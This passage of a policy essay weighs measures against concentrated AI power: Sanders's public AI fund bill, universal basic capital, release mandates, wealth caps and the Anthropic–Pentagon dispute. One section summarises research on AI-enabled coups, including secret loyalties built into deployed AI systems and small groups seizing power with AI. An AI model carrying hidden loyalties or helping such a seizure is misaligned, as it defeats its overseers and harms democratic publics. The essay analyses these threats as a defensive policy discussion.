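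The bill covers companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI chips and other hardware, advanced robotics, or models that took at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. That includes far more companies than the developers of frontier models, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) lists the huge number of "AI companies" first among the bill's practical problems. A company with other businesses would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days, which looks impossible for a company like Google.

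The shares would go into a fund run by an Independent Commission for Democratic AI. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the leaders of both houses of Congress. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in the companies. The commission would cast all the fund's votes and put as many representatives as it could on each board. These representatives would promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the interests of other shareholders.

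In the imaginary firm, the founder's stake would fall from 10% to 5% and the founder's votes from 51% to 25.5%. The fund would have 50% of the votes and other investors 24.5%. The fund could block any decision that needed a majority, but it would need one more vote to pass anything. Its directors would also learn what the internal model could do, and could argue about its use before any outsider had heard of it. A release mandate limited to public models would not provide that early knowledge and influence, and neither would a subscription for every citizen.

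The bill would seem to require Anthropic to issue the government a second Class F share and a second Class T share. The fund might then share both the founders' voting power and the trust's power to elect directors. The bill does not specify how two holders would share a right designed for a single holder.

Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would provide $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. It is unclear where the cash would come from, because many AI companies spend everything they earn on growth and the bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares. The fund's half of the imaginary firm would be worth $1 trillion, so 5% would be $50 billion. To pay the fund that much in dividends, the firm would have to distribute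 $100 billion among all its shareholders, an amount equal to its entire annual sales. Unless profits grew enormously, the fund would have to pay out less or sell shares, and selling would reduce its voting power.

Whenever a covered company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the government an equal number. Selling shares would therefore dilute the existing owners twice as much as it does now, so companies would borrow more instead. A start-up that passed the $200 million threshold would lose half its equity at once, so investors would pay less for its shares from the beginning.

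Critics also object to the votes. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1000 a month* (2026) argues that directors who put other goals ahead of profit would destroy the wealth that the fund is meant to share. This trade-off is real but may be modest. A decision that cut the fund's value by 1% would reduce the annual payment by about $10 a person, and many people might accept that for a safer model. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* warns that government directors would slow innovation. Sanders does want the public to be able to slow AI down, but the bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies. A court might find that the commission had broken this rule if it voted for the same slowdown at every leading developer.

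The bill went to the Senate Finance Committee on June 18, 2026 (FastDemocracy, 2026). It is unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Milder versions of the idea have wider support. OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen "a stake in AI-driven economic growth". Altman told Sanders that he agreed in principle with some public ownership, though not 50%, and President Trump said he liked the idea too. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* reports that Trump and Altman then began to favour a voluntary scheme. A stake in growth need not include voting rights, and companies that volunteer shares can choose to give non-voting ones.

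### How much control citizens would get

In *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026), Trammell and Ho order such proposals by how much control citizens would have over capital, meaning the machines, buildings and companies that produce income.

| Scheme | What people receive | How they control the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | They do not |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | By electing politicians who tax and regulate companies |
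| Sovereign wealth fund | Income from shares that the state owns | Through the state, which also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Shares or other assets of their own | By voting their own shares |
| Universal basic capital with shut-off devices | Equipment of their own, with a switch | By directing it, stopping it or even destroying it |

Shares are also harder to escape than taxes. If a company moves abroad, the government may lose the tax revenue, but shareholders still receive their dividends. Trammell and Ho add that control does not always increase down the list, because a democratic state that used its fund's votes aggressively might give citizens more influence than they would have as millions of separate shareholders.

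The argument for going beyond a basic income is that the promise to pay it may not last. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps because employers needed educated workers, and those workers lived close together and could strike. If machines did all the work, the state would lose a major reason to keep paying people, and companies might stop obeying the state. If people could switch off capital, they would regain something like the power to strike.

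Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. Taxpayers also keep one another paying, because their taxes fund the legal system that punishes anyone who refuses. This arrangement could last indefinitely. But they point out that robot owners could likewise all agree to give to charity and shun anyone who stopped, so the same reasoning would justify relying on philanthropy, which nobody proposes.

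I find the example of pensioners only partly reassuring. Pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them once worked, and nearly every worker expects to become one. They also live among people whose labour the state still needs. Of these protections, only the vote would remain for a whole population whose labour had lost its value.

Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might hand out capital even if a basic income were generous enough for people to buy shares themselves. People used to living on wages may save too little. Widespread share ownership may protect neighbours as well as owners, as some of the American founders believed gun ownership did. And one large fund can buy into private companies and organise its votes more cheaply than millions of individuals can.

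The shut-off devices are more an illustration than a plan, and Trammell and Ho acknowledge that they could be extremely dangerous. The imaginary firm has one chip for every 340 Americans. If each group of 340 had a switch for one chip, a tenth of the groups could stop 100,000 chips without going to court. But a hostile state that broke into the system could stop every chip. Buterin's plan for chips that need weekly approval would create a similar switch, but three international bodies would hold it.

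### A model of who owns the machines

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare many of these policies in a simple economic model. Output depends on physical capital (*K*), human mental work (*H*) and AI software (*AI*):

*Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*))

Every machine needs instructions, which can come from a person or from AI. Machines and instructions are complements, so more of one is of little use without more of the other. As long as some essential tasks still need people, human work stays scarce and keeps a share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, human work is no longer necessary. Software becomes abundant because it is easy to copy onto whatever hardware exists. Chips and robots are then the bottleneck, and the share of income that goes to physical capital approaches 100%.

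Inequality then depends on who owns that capital, which is distributed much less equally than the ability to work. Growiec and colleagues cite estimates of the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares.

In the model, a tax on tokens might work for a while and then lose its effect, because it falls on software, whose share of income eventually shrinks towards zero. A tax on capital keeps its effect, and if the state pays out the proceeds equally, incomes become more equal. But only universal basic capital changes endowments, the paper's term for what people own before taxes and payments.

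An economy of ten people and ten robots makes the difference clear. Each robot earns $10 a year, and one person owns them all.

| Policy | Owner's robots | Robots for each other person | Owner's income | Income of each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | $100 | $0 |
| 50% tax on robot income, shared equally | 10 | 0 | $55 | $5 |
| Half the robots, shared equally | 5.5 | 0.5 | $55 | $5 |

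The two policies produce the same incomes. But if the government later repeals the tax, nine people have nothing, whereas those who own half a robot keep it unless somebody takes it away. Their income also rises as robots earn more, while a fixed cash payment falls behind. Growiec and colleagues expect capital owners to lobby against raising such payments in line with profits.

Universal basic capital works only if people cannot sell their shares or accumulate more. Otherwise, those who need cash will sell to those who have it, and ownership will become concentrated again. Tradable slices of compute have the same weakness.

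The finding about endowments follows largely from how the model defines them, since taxing income, unlike transferring ownership, does not change who owns what. It is also a first approximation. Growiec and colleagues assume that the distribution of capital stays the same unless a policy targets it, but a heavy annual wealth tax would shrink the largest fortunes over time. They leave out most details of markets and people's preferences, so they do not estimate how large any effect would be. They also assume that AI remains under human control and that governments can still enforce property rights.

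Public ownership is also harder in a country whose robots and AI services belong to foreigners, because the country has less capital of its own to share out. One proposal the paper reviews would base each company's contribution on its sales there, so foreign companies would have to contribute too.

The model also leaves out voting, so it cannot show whether more equal ownership would disperse control. Suppose the imaginary firm issued the same new shares as under Sanders's bill, but gave them directly to citizens. Citizens would have 50% of the votes, the founder 25.5% and other investors 24.5%. If citizens cast only 30% of their votes and everyone else cast all of theirs, the founder would have 39% of the votes cast and would need fewer than one in five of the others to win. Citizens could let fund managers vote for them, but if most chose the same few, those managers would decide who ran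 the firm.

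## How the proposals help or undermine one another

A government that wanted to limit the imaginary founder's power might lack the political strength to adopt every measure at once and have to choose where to start. Buterin would start by spreading technology. He thinks this works better than taxing wealth, because it acts on the source of concentrated power and restrains governments as well as billionaires.

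### Spreading technology or taxing wealth

Buterin's argument begins with economies of scale. Someone with twice another person's resources can often make more than twice as much progress, so a year later the ratio between them might be 2.02 instead of 2. If the ratio kept growing by 1% a year, it would reach 4 in about 70 years. This process used to be slower because large organisations were clumsy and their ideas leaked out as workers changed jobs and rivals took products apart. Automation reduces the clumsiness, and fewer ideas leak out now that a company can let the whole world use a product that nobody outside can inspect or change.

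Piketty describes a similar process, in which fortunes outgrow the economy because the rate of return on capital exceeds the rate of economic growth. He favours a global wealth tax, while Buterin would rather spread the technology that produces the fortunes. Buterin objects that a wealth tax does nothing to restrain authoritarian governments and may leave a society less able to resist them.

He is only partly right about the source, because money and technology produce each other. The founder's fortune buys chips, the chips make a better model possible, and the model adds to the fortune. A government could interrupt this cycle at any point. If the fortune earns 30% a year, either a release rule that wiped out the return or an annual 23% tax on the fortune would stop it growing. But other people can use a released model straight away, whereas a tax helps them only if the government spends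 the money well.

A company can also release its technology while the same shareholders keep the profits and votes. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open and announced the share plan that protects Zuckerberg's control. Outsiders gained a good model but no say over Meta's chips or its next model.

Whether diffusion restrains governments depends on who enforces it. Companies rarely give up valuable secrets unless forced to, which usually takes a state with courts, inspectors and control over a large market. China's rules on technology transfer, one of Buterin's examples, had force because the government could shut foreign companies out of the country, but they did not make that government any easier to resist. Buterin also imagines a coalition that tells everyone to share technology at a reasonable pace or face exclusion. This threat might work against a government that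 needs the coalition's trade, but it would be weak against the United States, where five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute.

His better answer is adversarial interoperability, the writer Cory Doctorow's term for making a product that works with someone else's without permission, such as cheap ink for a brand-name printer. This mostly requires the state to leave people alone. An AI equivalent might be a law that let customers train rival models on the output of a developer's models, even if the developer objects. No agency would need the power to demand model weights. However, outsiders could learn only from models on sale, and foreign rivals would benefit too.

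In worrying about defencelessness, Buterin assumes that rich people stand up to governments. Yet he himself complains that technology leaders have recently done the opposite, pushing the world's most powerful government towards their own goals and making it more powerful still. A fortune protects other people from the state only while its owner is independent of the state. Also, a company's ability to refuse a government comes mainly from its own revenue and legal rights, which a tax on its founder's personal wealth leaves in place.

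### When a developer refused the Pentagon

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Department of War and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It would not allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, but the department wanted permission for any lawful use.

Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, arguing that the word "lawful" offered too little protection. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he said, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also said that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He pointed out that these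 threats were contradictory, since the first treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential. In *Warren, Kim Statement on Reports Secretary Hegseth May Use DPA*, Democratic senators Warren and Kim objected that Congress had passed the act for emergencies, but their statement had no legal force.

The department carried out the first threat in March 2026. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. It relied on two statutes, making a separate designation under each. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public comments, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

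The second statute covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. Although the judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, they said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On that reading, a software supplier could become a security risk merely because it can cut off customers who don't pay, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

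The ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration urged the court on November 18 not to rehear it.

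Anthropic and the department can each claim to be the check on the other. A company that could veto an elected government's military decisions would itself be a worrying concentration of power, though Amodei says Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. The department could have solved that problem by ending the contract, but its order also put pressure on Anthropic's business with every defence contractor.

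The pressure on Anthropic had limits. The appeals court noted that the company's reported valuation had risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. In May, officials were trying to adopt its Mythos model while defending the ban, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Some of the remedies for corporate power would have made it easier for the government to win its dispute with Anthropic. If the law had required Anthropic to publish Claude's weights, the department could have run the model on its own servers and trained the restrictions out of it. Anthropic's refusal would have had little practical effect. This seriously weakens Buterin's claim that diffusion restrains governments, because a government with an army and a surveillance service may gain more from a released model than anyone else.

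Public ownership could have had a similar effect. If the public fund had held half of Anthropic's votes, an administration that controlled it would have needed only a few more votes from other shareholders to defeat directors who insisted on the restrictions. A wealth cap would have affected the company less, but it requires someone to value founders' shares every year, and an official could threaten founders with a very high valuation.

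### AI-enabled coups

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines a more extreme danger, that a very small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that person. The leaders of an AI developer could build secret loyalties into systems that the armed forces later deploy. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, hacking, persuasion or planning.

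A wealth cap would do little to stop a president or general from using AI to seize power, because neither needs a personal fortune to do it. Mandatory open-sourcing would make access less exclusive and let outsiders search the published model for secret loyalties, although the army might be using a different version. But it would also give a would-be dictator a capable model that they could train to be loyal to them without any developer's help.

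Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share frontier capabilities with several stakeholders. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Sharing capabilities with several stakeholders is much narrower than universal access. A few hundred investigators, auditors and security experts with the best model could help to detect a plot or defend against it without the developer having to give the model to eight billion people.

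Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview through Glasswing, its early-access programme for selected defenders. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, argues that a model this good at hacking reduces the number of people needed for targeted disruption. The essay calls Glasswing a useful precedent but objects that a few private actors decide who can prepare. If the White House chose the recipients, the decision would still rest with a few people. A statute could instead name recipients that do not answer to one another, such as Congress's auditors, the courts and several state governments.

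### Designs that give the state less

Dividing power works only if the people who share it are independent of one another. Suppose a would-be autocrat has a 20% chance of capturing any one oversight body. If a dangerous use of AI needs approval from three independent bodies, the chance of capturing all of them is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If one president can appoint and dismiss the members of all three, that chance could be close to 20%. Requiring three approvals also blocks more good requests. If each body independently refuses a fifth of them by mistake, only 51% get through.

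The same reasoning applies to a public fund. Under Sanders's bill, the worst case is an alliance between the founder, who has 25.5% of the imaginary firm's votes, and an administration that has captured the fund's 50%. If ten separately chosen trustees each cast a tenth of the fund's votes, the administration would have to capture five of them to give the alliance a majority.

If citizens own shares individually, an administration has no central fund to capture. To gain control, it would have to seize shares from millions of people or change the law, and either would be hard to hide. But scattered owners often don't vote, which would help the founder. Citizens could delegate routine decisions to trustees and keep a collective veto over major ones, such as a merger or the removal of limits on surveillance.

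Buterin points to Lido, a working system with some of these features. Lido is a pool on the Ethereum network that manages about 24% of the currency holders have deposited to help run the network. Dozens of operators run it, and depositors can veto its decisions. He thinks people would worry much more about a single company with the same share, though he co-founded Ethereum and is not a neutral judge. Lido's operators mostly run software under fixed rules, whereas the directors of an AI developer have to make new decisions quickly. Buterin accepts that power is harder to divide when an organisation needs to act with a clear purpose.

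Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues would spread authority over AI among many institutions, on the model of federalism and the separation of powers. They acknowledge that this requires a government structure that can distribute power. Such designs can make it harder to capture a democracy, but they can't force a dictatorship to share power.

### Where the measures conflict

A release mandate shrinks the profits that a public fund would share. Vincent and colleagues explain that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and anyone who wants a return on producing it has to limit copying. In the earlier example, the imaginary firm had $60 billion a year left after running costs, and rival hosts reduced that to $10 billion. Even if the firm paid out all the money left over, a fund with half the shares would receive $5 billion a year instead of $30 billion,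 or about $15 for each American instead of $88.

But customers would save $50 billion, twice what the fund would lose. The public as a whole could therefore gain, though the savings would go mostly to heavy users of AI, while the fund pays everyone equally.

The more serious conflict is that a government dependent on the fund's income would have a reason to delay or weaken the mandate. It would also be making rules for a market in which it had a stake, which Buterin wants governments to avoid. A fund that owned part of every large company would have less reason to oppose the mandate, because cheaper AI would raise profits at the firms that use it.

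Access programmes can strengthen the companies they buy from. Suppose one developer received half of the $65 billion a year needed to give every American adult a subscription. If it spent 40% of that on running the model, as the imaginary firm does, it would have $19.5 billion left. At $2 per chip-hour, it could rent about 1.1 million chips for a year, more than the imaginary firm owns, and use them to train its next model. People who had grown used to its service might not switch. A legislature could limit each provider to, say, a fifth of the money, and let people spend their allowance with companies that host open-weight models.

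A wealth cap would force founders to sell shares, and no household could own more than a small fraction of them. The likeliest buyers are institutions that the cap doesn't cover, such as fund managers, rival technology companies and foreign governments' investment funds. Trammell and Ho raise the possibility that large investors will have such advantages that managing wealth becomes a natural monopoly, meaning a business that one giant provider can run more cheaply than several. If every founder had to sell at once, share prices would also fall, and those institutions would buy at a discount.

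The law could limit each buyer to 1% of the firm and cancel the shares' special voting rights when they are sold. It would also have to treat buyers under common control as one, or a rival could buy 10% through ten companies.

### Combinations that work better together

A release mandate and public access complement each other, because the mandate gives hosts a model to run and an allowance gives people the means to pay for it. If competition halved the price, as it did for the imaginary firm's customers, the $65 billion access programme would cost about $32 billion. The government could use some of the savings to compensate developers for publishing early. It could also pay universities and states to host the models, so that people would not all depend on the same few cloud companies.

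Wealth caps work better if special voting rights end first. A founder who later has to give up shares then also gives up control, and no buyer can acquire a majority of the votes with a tenth of the shares. If the caps come first, founders have time to move their votes into something like Anthropic's Class F share, which has no monetary value, so a cap would not apply to it.

Limits on wealth could also make the other measures easier to pass, since rich opponents would have less to spend on fighting them. But they could still use their full fortunes to fight the first limit. A government might do better to begin with measures that take less from owners, such as access for independent overseers, who could also find out whether stronger measures are necessary.

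### A gradual shift and a sudden lead

Buterin said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the shape of AI progress matters as well as its speed. If every developer's AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them stay constant, but if growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. In the worst case, one developer makes a sudden leap and finds every further improvement before anyone else can follow.

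Even under steady exponential growth, the value of a lead depends on how fast AI improves. If the useful work that AI can do on each chip doubles every year, the imaginary firm's six-month lead makes its chips about 1.4 times as productive as those running the best public model. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes them 64 times as productive.

A law requiring publication after nine months would leave the public behind by a factor of 1.7 in the first case and 512 in the second. A legislature could instead set the deadline by capability, for example by requiring a new release whenever the developer's best internal system became twice as productive as the best model the public could download. This would require reliable tests of the developer's internal systems.

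| Measure | Gradual shift over decades | Lead gained within months |
|---|---|---|
| Public access | Helps people take part as work changes | Continues, but covers only models on sale |
| Release mandate | Reduces dependence on one supplier | Misses a model that the developer never launches |
| Annual wealth tax | Can restrain fortunes that earn ordinary returns | The first bill may come a year after the lead opens |
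| Wealth cap | Can break up fortunes, and control too if votes lapse | Takes the money after the founder has used the model |
| Public voting shares | Give citizens influence over growing companies | Let directors object at once if they are already on the board |
| Access for independent overseers | Makes scrutiny routine | Can start on the first day of internal use if the law is already in force |

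If the shift takes decades, legislators have time to pass these measures and correct their mistakes, and a delay of a few years before a rule takes effect hardly matters. For example, the European Commission proposed its USB-C rule in September 2021, and phone makers had to comply from the end of 2024. California's governor signed the training-data law AB 2013 in September 2024, and it took effect in January 2026.

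If the shift is slow, people may instead lose their bargaining power before they have secured anything in return. Trammell and Ho warn that politically feasible options may start to narrow. That is a good reason to give people shares early, while employers and governments still need their work.

If one developer gains its lead within months, a new law would almost certainly come too late. An existing wealth tax might value the founder's shares only once a year, which is too infrequent to catch such a rapid gain. Forcing the developer to publish its system then would end its monopoly but also give everyone, including hostile states, a system that the developer might not know how to control. Sharing access with several accountable institutions is safer, provided the law already names them and they have the staff, secure equipment and clearances to start at once. Public directors could also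 help, but only if they could tell those institutions what they learned.

Access alone would not stop a founder who ignored the overseers' objections. Somebody would also need the authority to pause the system. Buterin's proposed chips, which would need weekly approval to keep running, are one way to enforce a pause, but manufacturers would have to build in that mechanism years in advance.

Courts would struggle to keep up with new models. Judges can issue temporary orders within days, but nearly six months passed between the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic in March and the California court's decision to set it aside in August. If overseers had to sue for access to the imaginary firm's internal model and the case took as long, the founder would have sole access for about half a year, and by then the firm might have replaced the model with a better one.
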